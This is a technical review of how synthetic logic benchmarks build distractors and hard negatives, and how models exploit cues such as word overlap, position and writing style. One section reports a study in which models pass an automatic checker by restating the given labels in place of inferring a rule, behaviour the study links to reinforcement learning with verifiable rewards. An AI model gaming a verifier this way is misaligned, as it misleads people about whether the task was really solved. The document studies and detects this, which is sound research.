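A distractor that resembles a premise can change what the premises prove. FLD's example of an altered logical form has this effect. With daxes, blicks and wugs, the original and the distractor are:

- Every blick that is a dax is a wug.
- Every blick that is not a dax is a wug.

Suppose a problem includes the rules "every blick is a dax" and "every dax is a wug", which together imply that every blick is a wug. It also includes the facts "Rex is a dax" and "Rex is a blick". If the program deletes the first fact to make "Rex is a wug" unprovable, the query still follows from the second, so the label "unknown" would be wrong.

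Some problems in the first version of FLD had contradictory proofs, one supporting "proved" and another "disproved". Morishita and colleagues don't give the cause, though badly chosen distractors could produce such errors. After they corrected the corpus, the proof accuracy of a fully trained model rose from 66.4% to 75.8%.

The weakened premises in FLD×2 are safer because each one follows from the original premise and so adds no new conclusions while the original is present. But if the program deletes the original to make a negative example, the weaker version may be enough to complete the proof. For instance, if Rex is a dax and another premise makes him a blick, "Every dax that is also a blick is a wug" can replace "Every dax is a wug" in proving that Rex is a wug. A solver should therefore check the finished problem, including its distractors.

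Distractors meant to share no symbols with the main chain still need checking. Islam and colleagues drew symbols at random without ensuring they were all different, and later found two prompts in which a distractor shared a symbol with the main chain. Both prompts still contained the intended contradiction.

### Distractors that stand out

A model that can recognise distractors by their style can ignore them without reasoning. In CRiT-QA, the correct chain comes from rewritten versions of existing passages, while a language model writes a short new paragraph for each distractor step. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that differences in style could become a shortcut. Both models they tested scored zero when given only the question, which rules out memorised answers but not this shortcut. A better check would be to train a classifier to identify the distractor paragraphs without showing it the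 question.

A distractor's position can also identify it, even when the program chooses that position at random. PrOntoQA lists its other rules in the order of the chain, with the rules about each concept next to one another. The distractor usually interrupts this order. In the dumpus problem, the rule about yumpuses comes between a rule about tumpuses and one about zumpuses, two concepts that are adjacent on the chain. Shuffling all the premises would remove this clue.

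Distractors also make problems longer, which can lower scores regardless of their content. A model has more text to search and may reach its token limit before it answers. Islam and colleagues exclude these cut-off answers from their accuracy figures. *Lost in the Noise* found that models didn't write more when distractors were longer, so input length doesn't explain the extra reasoning that look-alike passages cause, though it could still affect accuracy. A designer can control for length by comparing connected distractors with the same number of disjoint ones of equal length.

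## Swapping in semantically close predicates

A designer can also make a hard negative by leaving the premises alone and changing one word of the query. When the problems use ordinary words, the choice of word matters:

> Ann trained at Northgate. Everyone who trained at Northgate is a doctor. Query: Ann is a doctor.

Neither "Ann is a sailor" nor "Ann is a nurse" follows from these premises. A model can reject the first without reasoning because it is off topic. The second is on topic, so a model that accepts whatever sounds related to the premises will get it wrong.

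Word overlap can reveal a query's label even when the query shares a topic with the argument. In JustLogic, "uncertain" queries share a topic with the argument's conclusion, but Chen and colleagues found that the premises contain only 29% of these queries' content words, compared with 85% for true queries and 83% for false ones. A rule based on word overlap and negation phrases scores 71.8% from the text alone. (The 79.6% given earlier also requires the generator's record of which sentences are the same.) A bag-of-words classifier given both premises and query scored only 37.0%, because it adds up evidence from single words and can't compare the two texts.

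It is less clear that models exploit the overlap. Llama3-70B scores 49.1% on the questions where the rule fails, compared with 64.6% overall. But about nine in ten of those questions are labelled "true" or "false", and Llama3-70B scores 47.6% on all questions with those labels. Its tendency to answer "uncertain" too often could explain the whole drop.

Changing a single predicate keeps the rest of the query the same, but "nurse" is missing from the premises about Ann, so a model can predict the label by checking whether the word appears there. The designer can fix this by adding "Ben trained at Southgate" and "Everyone who trained at Southgate is a nurse", then asking whether Ann is a doctor, whether she is a nurse, and the same two questions about Ben. Each predicate now appears in one positive and one negative query.

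When the vocabulary is balanced this thoroughly, "sailor" would hide the overlap as well as "nurse" does. Closeness matters more when the wording varies. If the premises say that Northgate graduates "practise medicine", a model can't match words exactly and may rely on similarity of meaning instead. That similarity favours "doctor" over "sailor" but barely distinguishes "doctor" from "nurse".

### Choosing the neighbour

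One source of neighbours is a lexical database such as WordNet, which links words by relations like "is a kind of". Starting from "doctor", a program could go up to a parent such as "health professional" and down to another of its children, "nurse". *Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) makes negatives this way from ontologies, which are formal catalogues of concepts and their relations. It calls a pair of children of the same parent a hard negative and a random pair a soft one.

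The program must not stop at the parent, because every doctor is a health professional and the swapped statement would still follow. *NeuralLog* (2021) describes a system that makes valid inferences this way, for instance by replacing "swim" with "move". Negation reverses the direction of valid inference. "Ann is not a doctor" implies that she is not a surgeon, but she could still be some other kind of health professional. *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models* (2018) swapped pairs such as "footbridge" and "bridge" between premise and hypothesis and labelled the results by hand, since the swap can change the answer.

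Word vectors offer a second method. These are lists of numbers learned from the contexts in which words occur, and the usual measure of closeness between two vectors u and v is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A program that ranks its vocabulary by closeness to "doctor" might return "physician", "surgeon", "nurse", "hospital" and "sailor", in that order. The closest words are the riskiest substitutes, because "physician" is a synonym and every surgeon is a doctor. "Hospital" is also unsuitable, because a person can't be a hospital. The program needs a filter that removes these three words and keeps "nurse".

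*Distributional Negative Sampling for Knowledge Base Completion* (2019) used vector similarity to make false facts for training. This improved almost every measure on three benchmarks compared with random replacement. In *Analysis of the Impact of Negative Sampling on Link Prediction* (2017), two models did well with close negatives on a benchmark drawn from the database Freebase, but a third, TransE, did not improve.

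The third method is to ask a language model for a near miss. Shown the problem about Ann, it might suggest "Ann is a nurse" or "Ann teaches doctors". *Do General NLP Embeddings Capture Ontological Reasoning?* (Babaei Giglou, D'Souza and Auer, 2026) used a Qwen model to build AVA, a set of 171,007 triplets from 163 ontologies. Each triplet has a true statement, a paraphrase of it and a near miss. One true statement is that an online gaming account is a type of online account. One of its near misses says the gaming account is a type of online chat account. Another says it is a subclass of "an agent", which is hardly close in meaning, so the model doesn't always produce a close predicate when asked for one.

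All three methods aim at meaning, unlike the word-flipping distractors in FLD, which preserve only the part of speech.

### Negatives that are true

The main danger of a close predicate is that the new query may be true. Suppose the premises prove that Ann is a surgeon and nothing else about her.

| Query | Premises alone | Premises plus ordinary word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is a surgeon | proved | proved |
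| Ann is a doctor | unknown | proved |
| Ann is a nurse | unknown | unknown |
| Ann is a toddler | unknown | disproved |

A program that replaces "surgeon" with "doctor" and labels the result "unknown" creates a false negative, at least for readers who use the words' meanings, because every surgeon is a doctor. Replacing "doctor" with "surgeon" is safe because not every doctor is a surgeon. Replacing "surgeon" with a sibling term such as "nurse" usually justifies the label "unknown" but not "false", since one person could be both.

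Telling the model to use only the premises makes the middle column correct. It also penalises a model for using its knowledge that surgeons are doctors, so the score partly measures how well the model can ignore the meanings of words.

A designer who wants labels that also respect word meanings has to screen the swaps. He and colleagues accept two concepts as a negative pair only if they pass two tests:

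- The ontology remains consistent, and both concepts can still have members, after adding the assumption that nothing belongs to both.
- No named concept falls under both.

The second test rejects "musician" and "teacher" if the ontology lists "music teacher" under both. It also rejects "surgeon" and "doctor", because "surgeon" falls under both. He et al. call the result "assumed disjointness" because ontologies are incomplete, so two classes with no recorded shared member may still overlap. A synonym that the ontology doesn't record would pass both tests.

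Random replacement can also produce false negatives. *DELE* (2024) gives an example with two rules: everything that is both an A and a B is an E, and every F is a B. To make a negative from the first rule, a program replaces E with one of the four concepts A, B, E and F. Choosing A or B gives a trivially true statement, and choosing E returns the original rule, so three of the four choices produce true statements. Excluding E would still leave two true statements out of three.

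*Enhancing Geometric Ontology Embeddings for EL++ with Negative Sampling* (2024) filters out false negatives by computing which statements follow from the ontology and deleting them from the proposed negatives. This improved predictions of protein interactions but made little difference to predictions of protein function. The method only approximates the set of statements that follow, so some false negatives may remain.

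### Invented words and written relations

Invented words avoid the problem because a model has no background knowledge about them. But they also have no meanings, so "blick" is no closer a substitute for "wug" than "zorp" is. Invented words can be similar only in spelling, as PrOntoQA's "dumpus" and "yumpus" are.

The premises can make two predicates close in a limited sense. If every wug is a fep and every blick is a fep, then wugs and blicks are siblings in that problem's hierarchy. A designer can swap siblings and check each swap with a solver. This tests whether a model can distinguish predicates with similar positions in a hierarchy, but not predicates with similar meanings.

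Some generators produce the same logic in several vocabularies. *LogicSkills* (2026) has English sentences and a nonsense version called Carrollian, and includes five structurally similar invalid conclusions for every valid one. The generator in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) can name its predicates with letters, random 20-character strings or film terms. The film terms all share a topic, so a model can't pick out a query by its subject. But they bring back the risk of false negatives, because a film that "has sequel" is ordinarily "part of franchise" even when the premises don't connect the two.

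A designer can keep real words and include the logical relations between them in the problem. *ChaosBench-Logic v2* (Thomas, 2026) does this for systems that change over time, such as weather models. It has 27 predicates, linked by 31 implications and 47 exclusions. For example, "chaotic" implies "deterministic" and excludes "random" and "periodic". The labels take these relations into account, so replacing "chaotic" with "deterministic" doesn't produce a true statement labelled as false.

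Ten models did better on average on its near-miss questions, which are based on common misconceptions, than on plain questions about one predicate. They averaged about 0.45 and 0.32 respectively, on a scale where guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. The two groups ask about different things, and many questions depend on remembered facts about a system, so the difference in scores doesn't measure the effect of semantic closeness alone.

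### Close and random negatives compared

A direct test would take one set of synthetic logic problems and make two sets of negatives, one with semantically close words and one with unrelated words, keeping everything else the same. Such comparisons seem to be very rare, even among datasets from 2025 and 2026. The nearest evidence comes from word hierarchies.

*Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders* (2024) trained models on direct links in WordNet, such as "a pc is a computer", and tested them on indirect ones. Each true link came with ten false ones, made either from random words or mainly from siblings, which are words that share a parent category. The paper reported an F-score, which combines the share of accepted links that are true with the share of true links that are accepted.

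| Model | F-score, random negatives | F-score, sibling negatives |
|---|---|---|
| HyperbolicCone | 0.898 | 0.383 |
| PoincaréEmbed | 0.864 | 0.830 |
| MiniLM-L12, ordinary fine-tuning | 0.630 | 0.643 |
| MiniLM-L12, hierarchy training | 0.903 | 0.908 |

HyperbolicCone's precision and recall imply that, for each true link, it accepted an average of about 0.2 of the ten random negatives and 2.8 of the ten siblings. With random negatives alone, it would have looked nearly as good as the best model. The other models did not do much worse with siblings, possibly because they also trained on siblings in that condition. But when the two MiniLM-L12 models were transferred to an ontology of diseases, siblings lowered the F-score from 0.603 to 0.297 with ordinary fine-tuning and from 0.704 to 0.566 with hierarchy training.

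Older work on natural language inference also suggests that small changes of meaning can expose weak models. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (2018) introduced a test set with simpler sentences than SNLI and no new vocabulary, on which the best systems of the time did poorly. Two SNLI-trained models that are now long out of date scored about 65% on it in *Sentence Embeddings in NLI with Iterative Refinement Encoders* (2018).

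AVA shows that models can learn to spot near misses without learning much else. A model must place the true statement closer to its paraphrase than to the near miss, so guessing scores 50%. The best general-purpose model scored 73.9%. After training on AVA, the much smaller MPNET scored 98.9% on ontologies it hadn't trained on. But when MPNET was tested on finding a concept's parent in the Gene Ontology, its top-ranked answer was correct 5.1% of the time, down from 5.9% before training. Its results on this second task improved slightly for some other ontologies.

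Babaei Giglou and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned patterns specific to the generated negatives. One such pattern may be low word overlap with the original. The prompt asked for paraphrases with different wording and near misses with similar wording, so the statement that shares fewer words with the original is usually correct. Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B chose correctly only 21.7% of the time, so reversing its choices would score about 78%. Babaei Giglou and colleagues argue that a model can't succeed on AVA by relying on overlap, but this is true only if the model treats more overlap as a sign of truth. They also stress that AVA doesn't test entailment.

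### Near misses in photographs

Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues (2026), in *COCOLogic-V2*, apply a similar idea to images. Their dataset uses photographs from MSCOCO and ten rules about the objects in them. The Double Serving rule, for example, requires a photograph to contain exactly two of bottle, cup and pizza. They list every way to satisfy a rule, such as "bottle and cup but no pizza". They make a near-boundary negative by changing one condition, for instance to "bottle but no cup and no pizza", or by changing a required number of objects. All other negatives are far from the boundary.

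*Revisiting Inferential Benchmarks for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2023) had proposed a similar approach for databases of facts, choosing negatives that a simpler version of the rule would wrongly accept. For example, if the rule is that becoming a doctor takes training and a licence, a good negative is someone with training but no licence.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers in COCOLogic-V2. Balanced accuracy is the average of two scores, one on all positives and one on all negatives.

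| Information the model receives | Balanced accuracy | Positives | Near-boundary negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct object labels, small neural network | 99.6 | 99.6 | 94.3 |
| Correct object labels, linear model | 94.0 | 96.0 | 44.1 |
| Objects found by a detector, small neural network | 92.1 | 92.9 | 48.5 |
| The image, ResNet-50 | 86.8 | 86.5 | 40.5 |
| CLIP image features, small neural network | 86.5 | 92.2 | 27.1 |

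The CLIP model's figures imply that it correctly rejects about 81% of all negatives, but it wrongly accepts 73% of the near ones. Its balanced accuracy doesn't show this weakness because most negatives are easy.

Steinmann and colleagues infer that the models rely on the rough presence of relevant objects. This is plausible, but some failures have other causes. A linear model can't represent "exactly two of three", even with perfect labels. Object recognition errors also matter more near the boundary, where one missed cup can change the answer. But recognition errors should also lower accuracy on positives, and the detector-based network still gets 92.9% of those right. The difference suggests that the network tends to accept any image containing the right kinds of object.

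"Near" refers to the formula, not to how an image looks. One rule requires a dog or a car but not both, so its near negatives include every photograph with neither, such as a plate of food. The paper lists 113,190 training images of this type, but the whole training set has only 25,000. The four counts for that rule add up to 118,287, the size of MSCOCO's full training set, so 113,190 is probably the remainder of that collection, not the number of images used. Some other types have only three test images, so their scores are very uncertain.

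In a smaller version, each rule has 24 training images, and for most rules 12 of the 16 negatives are near. Claude Opus 4.7 classified 80.5% of near negatives and 65.9% of positives correctly, and GPT-5.5 showed the same pattern. These models inferred the rules from examples in the prompt, so the contrast with the larger version doesn't isolate the effect of the near negatives.

Steinmann and colleagues warn that other shortcuts remain. The Surf Trip rule requires equal numbers of people and surfboards, but a model could use the presence of water to predict whether the rule holds. Near negatives reveal this shortcut only if they also contain water.

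### Traces of the writer

When a language model writes the negatives, its style can become a cue. *When Hard Negatives Hurt* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one behind SimpleLogic) studies this in document search, where a model learns to rank a relevant document above irrelevant ones. The irrelevant documents can be "mined", meaning real documents that resemble the query, or written by a language model.

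Zhang and colleagues converted documents for 2,000 queries into vectors and grouped similar ones. About 24% of the model-written negatives fell into groups that contained nothing else, while no other type of document formed groups of its own. Many of these negatives were vague background text. The researchers then had the model list what a document must contain to answer the query, and write negatives that broke one requirement and imitated the style of real documents. The share of negatives in separate groups fell to 3%.

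They trained search models with different negatives and scored the top ten results from 0 to 100 on two question-answering benchmarks.

| Training negatives | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Mined | 56.75 | 77.15 |
| Model-written, simple prompt | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Model-written, guided prompt | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Mined plus simple | 53.16 | 74.33 |
| Mined plus guided, with a training penalty | 59.02 | 78.17 |

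If every relevant document is real and every irrelevant one is model-written, a search model can separate them by source without learning anything about relevance. It then fails on real documents. Guided writing alone didn't prevent this, even though it made the negatives look much more like real text. The penalty in the bottom row discourages the search model from giving all the model-written negatives similar scores, because similar scores would make their source easy to recognise.

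The same danger exists in reasoning data if the positives come from templates or people and the negatives come from a language model. Having one model write both doesn't fully solve the problem. In Proebsting and Poliak's experiment, each model wrote the hypotheses for all three labels, but the instructions differed by label. Simple classifiers that used only ten words still scored above 60%, compared with about 33% for guessing.

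A one-word swap leaves less room for style than a whole document does, so the effect is probably not as large here as in the search study. But the choice of word can still reveal which examples are negative. If the model nearly always replaces "doctor" with "nurse", the word "nurse" marks the negatives. Swapping in both directions, so that "nurse" is the correct word as often as it is the substitute, removes that cue.

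Román Jaimes avoided it by having a language model edit the premises instead. Phrases in the hypotheses that had almost always appeared with one label then appeared equally often with two. But the edits turned entailments into contradictions, contradictions into entailments, and neutral examples into one or the other, so no example with an edited premise is labelled "neutral". If the editing model's style is recognisable, a model can use it to rule out that label. A classifier given only the premises could test for this.

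## Tests that rewrite a problem and compare the answers

Researchers can test whether a model uses a cue by editing a problem in a way that has a known effect on the correct answer, then checking whether the model's answer changes or stays the same as it should. Srikanth and Rudinger did this by rewriting SNLI premises. The table shows some edits to the original Rex problem, whose premises prove that Rex is a fep.

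| Edit | Correct answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| Repeat "Every dax is a wug" | still proved |
| List the premises in a different order | still proved |
| Replace "dax" with "mip" throughout | still proved |
| "Every dax is a wug" becomes "Anything that is not a wug is not a dax" | still proved |
| "Every dax is a wug" becomes "Every dax that is also a blick is a wug" | unknown |
| "Every wug is a fep" becomes "No wug is a fep" | disproved |

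A good test includes edits that should change the answer and edits that should not. A model that always answers "proved" passes the first four tests, and a model that changes its answer whenever the text looks different may pass the last two. Selsam and colleagues used minimal edits to build training data, whereas here the edits are used to test a trained model.

### Small edits and equivalent rules

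Sanyal, Liao and Ren (2022), in *ROBUSTLR*, used both kinds of edit to test models trained for deduction. They first trained RoBERTa and several sizes of T5 on synthetic problems with the labels True, False and Unknown. On new problems from the same generator, the models had average F-scores between 0.92 and 1.00 across the three labels, with more weight on common labels.

The researchers then added a condition to a rule that the proof needed. In the simplest case, the fact is "Charlie is tall", the rule is "Erin is kind if Charlie is tall", and the query is "Erin is kind". Each problem of this type has seven versions.

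| Rule | Facts about Charlie | "Erin is kind" |
|---|---|---|
| if tall, then kind | tall | True |
| if tall and round, then kind | tall | Unknown |
| if tall and round, then kind | tall, round | True |
| if tall and round, then kind | tall, not round | Unknown |
| if tall and round, then not kind | tall | Unknown |
| if tall and round, then not kind | tall, round | False |
| if tall and round, then not kind | tall, not round | Unknown |

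Other sets of edits used "or" and "not". Across all three sets, RoBERTa and the two smaller T5 models averaged between 0.39 and 0.59, depending on the model and its training data. The largest T5, with 11 billion parameters, averaged 0.61, and three computer science students averaged 0.88.

These low scores show that the models had not learned what the operators mean, but they don't show which shortcut the models used instead. On the seven versions above, a model that ignored the condition "round" would score 0.26, and one that always answered "Unknown" would score 0.42. After training on problems with all three operators, RoBERTa scored 0.44 on this set and T5-Large scored 0.37, so neither clearly beat a model that always gives the same answer.

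Models did better on equivalent rewordings. One set merged two rules with the same conclusion into a single rule with "or", and most models scored above 0.9 on it. Another replaced each rule with its contrapositive, so that "if Charlie is tall, then Erin is kind" became "if Erin is not kind, then Charlie is not tall". The trained models mostly scored between 0.72 and 0.80, but the students scored only 0.81, so this form seems hard for people too. The RoBERTa result is uncertain because Sanyal and colleagues report it as 0.79 in one table and 0.40 in another.

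They also tested whether statistical features could explain the failures by removing every problem labelled "Unknown" and giving each set of premises equal numbers of true and false queries. RoBERTa's average on the edited problems rose from 0.47 to 0.83, still well below its score on familiar ones. They concluded that spurious features were not the only cause, since the new training set contained none.

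The balancing removes any cue in the premises alone, but cues that depend on comparing the premises with the query can remain. The control also makes the test easier. Without the "Unknown" rows, the table above has three versions left, and a model can get all three right by checking whether the rule's conclusion contains "not", without checking whether Charlie is round.

### Repeated and reordered premises

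*There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs* (Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues, 2025), a later study from Cardiff University, used much simpler problems. Each premise is either a single fact, such as "Alice is not timid", or two statements joined by "or", such as "Alice is noisy or Alice is cheerful". No proof needs more than three steps. The researchers trained eight language models of about 3 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 of these problems and had them answer only "yes" or "no".

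The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the best models, on problems from the training generator and from versions of the two SimpleLogic samplers. Guessing scores 50%.

| Change to the test problems | Training generator | Rule-Priority | Label-Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 99.1 | 99.0 | 99.1 |
| ten premises repeated | 98.0 | 93.2 | 94.9 |
| all premises shuffled | 98.3 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
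| single facts moved to the start | 97.7 | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| "or" sentences reworded with "if" | 88.8 | 82.9 | 77.8 |

Repeating or moving a sentence does not change what the premises prove, so a model with a sound procedure should not lose ten points of accuracy when the facts come first. The losses are largest on problems from other samplers, even though accuracy on those problems was just as high before the edits.

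The model probably learned something about premise order from the training generator. The generator adds premises one at a time and discards any that would contradict the earlier ones. A single fact rules out more possibilities than an "or" sentence does, so the generator is more likely to discard a fact late in the list. Ariyani and colleagues noticed that shuffling lowered accuracy even on problems from this generator, and they say the consistency checks bias where the facts appear.

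Training on altered problems helped with those particular alterations. When the researchers repeated up to ten premises in each training problem, repetition at test time lowered accuracy less, though it still lowered it on Label-Priority. Varying the position of the facts in training narrowed the differences in accuracy between positions, but accuracy on three-step Label-Priority problems fell.

The reasoning model o3-mini scored at least 98% at every depth on the unedited problems without any special training. Its few mistakes involved vocabulary, such as treating "podgy" and "overweight" as synonyms when they are unrelated properties in the problems. The sensitivity to order and repetition is therefore established for fairly small models that answer at once, but it may not extend to models that work through the steps.

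### When a failed rewrite is not a shortcut

Rewording caused the largest drop in the Cardiff study, and this result is the hardest to interpret. The reworded problems used sentences such as "If Alice is not noisy then Alice is cheerful", which means the same as "Alice is noisy or Alice is cheerful", but the model had trained only on sentences with "or". On three-step problems from the training generator, its accuracy fell from 97.6% to 76.0%. The model may have relied on a cue that the rewording removed, or it may have had a sound procedure for "or" sentences but been unable to interpret the new wording. New names and adjectives hardly affected its accuracy, so its answers at least did not depend on particular words.

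Testing models that have had no special training avoids part of this problem. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied 20 kinds of answer-preserving edit to problems from three logic benchmarks and gave the original and edited versions to six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This approach, which software engineers call metamorphic testing, needs no answer key because it only compares a model's answers to the two versions. The answers differed in 21 to 29% of pairs, depending on the model.

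Reordering the premises changed 14.8% of answers on average, and repeating a premise changed 15.9%. Replacing meaningful predicates with abstract symbols changed 34.0%. The largest change, 37.5%, came from adding a false alternative to the query, as in "TikTok has chat features or video features, or five times five equals one".

Some of these changes come from chance rather than reasoning errors. Two of the six models were reasoning models whose randomness the researchers could not switch off, so they could give different answers to the same question. Asking each unedited question twice would show how much of the inconsistency comes from chance.

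A rewrite can also change the problem by mistake. Zhou and colleagues convert each formula back into English, and their main example of a failure seems to be a correct answer. In the original problem, a text summarisation model "is trained with machine learning algorithms", which implies that there is at least one such algorithm. The rewritten premise is only that anything used to train the summarisation model is a machine learning algorithm, which would be true even if nothing had been used. The query is whether a certain kind of algorithm exists, so the tested model was right to change its answer from "True" to "Unknown".

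The researchers estimate that 1.4% of the reported failures are false alarms. They had GPT-5.4 screen 360 failures, then manually checked the 54 it flagged. But the screening compared each rewritten problem with its formula, so it could miss cases where the formula already misrepresented the original sentence. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) found several such formulas in FOLIO, one of the three benchmarks.

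Comparing answers also misses consistent errors. With the standard prompt, the models gave the same wrong answer to both versions in 14 to 22% of pairs, and these counted as passes. When a benchmark has reliable labels, researchers should therefore report how often a model gets both versions right. GPT-5.2 did so for 56.8% of pairs, though it got 73.3% of the original problems right.

### Listing the answers instead of finding the rule

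Researchers can avoid the difficulty of unfamiliar wording by rewriting a problem after the model has answered it and testing the same answer on the new version. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, did this with problems that describe several trains and their cars and label each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a short, general logical rule that explains the labels.

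In a small version, train0 has a red car and is eastbound, while train1 has a blue car and is westbound. The first line below is a good answer and the second is a shortcut, where ":-" means "if".

> eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).
>
> eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).

The shortcut just repeats the labels. An ordinary checker accepts it, because it tests only whether the answer gives every train in the problem the right label. The method that Helff and colleagues call Isomorphic Perturbation Testing adds a second check:

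1. Give the model the problem once and keep its answer.
2. Check the answer against the original trains and labels.
3. Rename every train and car, so that train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1. Leave properties such as "red" and all the relations unchanged.
4. Check the same answer against the renamed problem.
5. Count the answer as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second.

The rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but the list fails because no train is called train0 anymore. The model never receives the renamed problem, so misreading it can't be the cause of a failure.

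Some models wrote the list in the form of a rule. GPT-5 once wrote that a train is eastbound if it has car0_1 or one of several other named cars. Each car belongs to one train, so this rule is still a list of trains, and the renaming test detects it too.

The researchers tested models on 250 problems at each of four levels of difficulty. The table shows how many answers were shortcuts and the percentage of hard problems each model solved with a rule that passed both checks.

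| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 0 | 1 | 23 | 59 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 0 | 14 | 18 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 0 | 37 | 147 | 184 | 3% |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 2% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2% |

With the ordinary checker alone, GPT-5 nano would have appeared to solve about 77% of the hard problems instead of 3%. Models seem to use the shortcut mostly as a fallback, since it is almost absent from basic problems and becomes more common as real rules get harder to find. GPT-5 mini also used it more when given more computation per answer.

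Helff and colleagues link the behaviour to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker decides the reward. Eight models that they classify as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o and three Ministral models, produced no shortcuts. But two models trained with it, OLMo-3 32B and a smaller OLMo-3 model, also produced none. OLMo-3.1, which was trained with RLVR for longer, produced 13 in 1,000 problems. OpenAI has not published how it trained its models, so the researchers had to presume which ones used RLVR, which also weakens the comparison.

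Their training experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model in the same way for about 500 steps, except that one copy's reward came from the ordinary checker and the other's came from the check on renamed problems. Throughout training, they scored both copies with both checkers, on a scale with a maximum of 10.

With the ordinary checker, the ordinary score and the score on renamed problems rose together until about step 250. Then the ordinary score kept rising while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart. With the stricter checker, the two scores stayed almost equal throughout. The runs differed only in the checker, so the ordinary checker's weakness very probably caused the shortcut. However, the experiment covers one model of modest size and one kind of task, and it is not known how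 often this happens elsewhere.

The stricter check removed the reward for one kind of shortcut. Since the renaming leaves colours and lengths alone, a model could still list the eastbound trains by describing each one in full, as in "eastbound if it has a short red car and a long blue one, or three long green ones", and so on. Such a list would pass both checks, but testing the rule on new trains would catch it.

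### Planting a known shortcut

The training experiment worked well because the researchers knew which shortcut to look for. Researchers can also know this in advance if they plant a shortcut in the training data. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this in three small tasks. In one, the true rule is that the answer is "yes" if two numbers add up to at least 10, and the planted shortcut is to answer "yes" if the first number is at least 5. In the training data, 70% of the examples follow the shortcut and 30% follow the true rule. The test data follow only the true rule.

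After standard training, a small transformer averaged 68.8% accuracy on the three tasks, but only 19.4% on test problems where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The researchers then tried a method that compares each training example's effect on the model's weights with the change that would help most on a separate validation set. The method counts an example less if it pushes the weights in a different direction or mainly teaches the final answer rather than the steps before it, and also removes part of that example's effect on the weights. The two scores rose to 92.5% and 87.9%, compared with 76.0% and 54.6% for the best other method on each measure.

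A planted cue lets researchers measure exactly how often a model follows it and how well a detection method finds the affected examples. But if the program in this experiment labels 70% of the examples by the shortcut, as the description suggests, then most training labels are wrong where the two rules disagree. A model that fitted this data perfectly would follow the shortcut in those cases and score 0% on them at test time. In SimpleLogic and the other logic benchmarks, by contrast, the label is meant to be correct every time, and the cue is only correlated with it.

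The repair also relied on 500 validation examples that follow only the true rule. Someone who doesn't know what the cue is would not have such a set, unless a second generator happened to lack the cue. And the model has only 3.2 million parameters, so the size of the improvement is weak evidence about large language models.

Equally strong cues may affect one task and not another. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) planted cues while training a model to choose between a search engine and a programming tool. A cue planted in factual questions taught the model to search when the cue appeared, even in mathematics problems. On the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the measure of unnecessary searches rose by up to 39.2. A matching cue planted in mathematics problems raised unnecessary use of the programming tool by at most 3.8. During training, the model had kept improving on the factual questions but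 hardly improved on the mathematics, so it may have learned the cue only where it was also learning the task. If so, a model's failure to learn a planted cue is weak evidence that it would resist a natural one.

Researchers can also plant a hint in the test question. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) classifies a response as shortcut reasoning if the answer is right with the hint and wrong without it. This catches models that needed the hint, but not models that used it on a problem they could have solved anyway.

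### Scoring the proof as well as the label

Each rewriting test checks for shortcuts using one kind of edit. Requiring a proof and checking it is a more general safeguard, because a cue that reveals the label usually doesn't reveal the steps. For example, a T5 model got most labels right on Morishita and colleagues' deep problems but none of the proofs.

Zheng and colleagues checked 10,830 written answers from ten language models on three logic benchmarks. In their system, a language model translates each sentence of an answer into a formula. The theorem prover Vampire then tests whether that sentence follows from the premises, and whether the conclusion follows from the correct sentences together.

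They found many correct labels without valid proofs, especially from models not trained to reason at length. GPT-3.5 labelled the statement "Fiona is not big" correctly, but it gave the irrelevant reason that Anne is big. Another model based its proof on an added fact that the premises didn't support. DeepSeek-R1 gave fully correct reasoning for over 96% of the problems from a version of PrOntoQA, though other models had similar label accuracy.

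Translation is the system's weak point. The system failed to analyse about 1% of answers on the two synthetic benchmarks but 32% on FOLIO, whose sentences were written by people. It also translates again whenever the result contradicts the known label. This could sometimes favour a wrong translation that happens to give the expected result.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) avoids translation by asking models for proofs in a simple formal language that a program can check directly. On one proof-writing task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. On MATH 500, which scores only final answers, the same models were within four points of each other. Some of the wider spread on the proof task may reflect skill with the notation, although the checker tolerates minor slips in it.

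A model that writes a valid proof may not have used it to reach the label. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) trained models on synthetic arithmetic and found that they skipped their own written steps more often when a problem had a shortcut. This matters less for measuring ability, because a valid proof shows that the model can solve the problem, however it reached the label.

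Proof scoring has a larger limitation for negative examples. Ariyani and colleagues point out that a chain of steps can't easily show that something does not follow, and Zheng and colleagues used only statements that the premises either prove or refute. A model could answer "unknown" because a sentence is missing, and there would be no proof to check.

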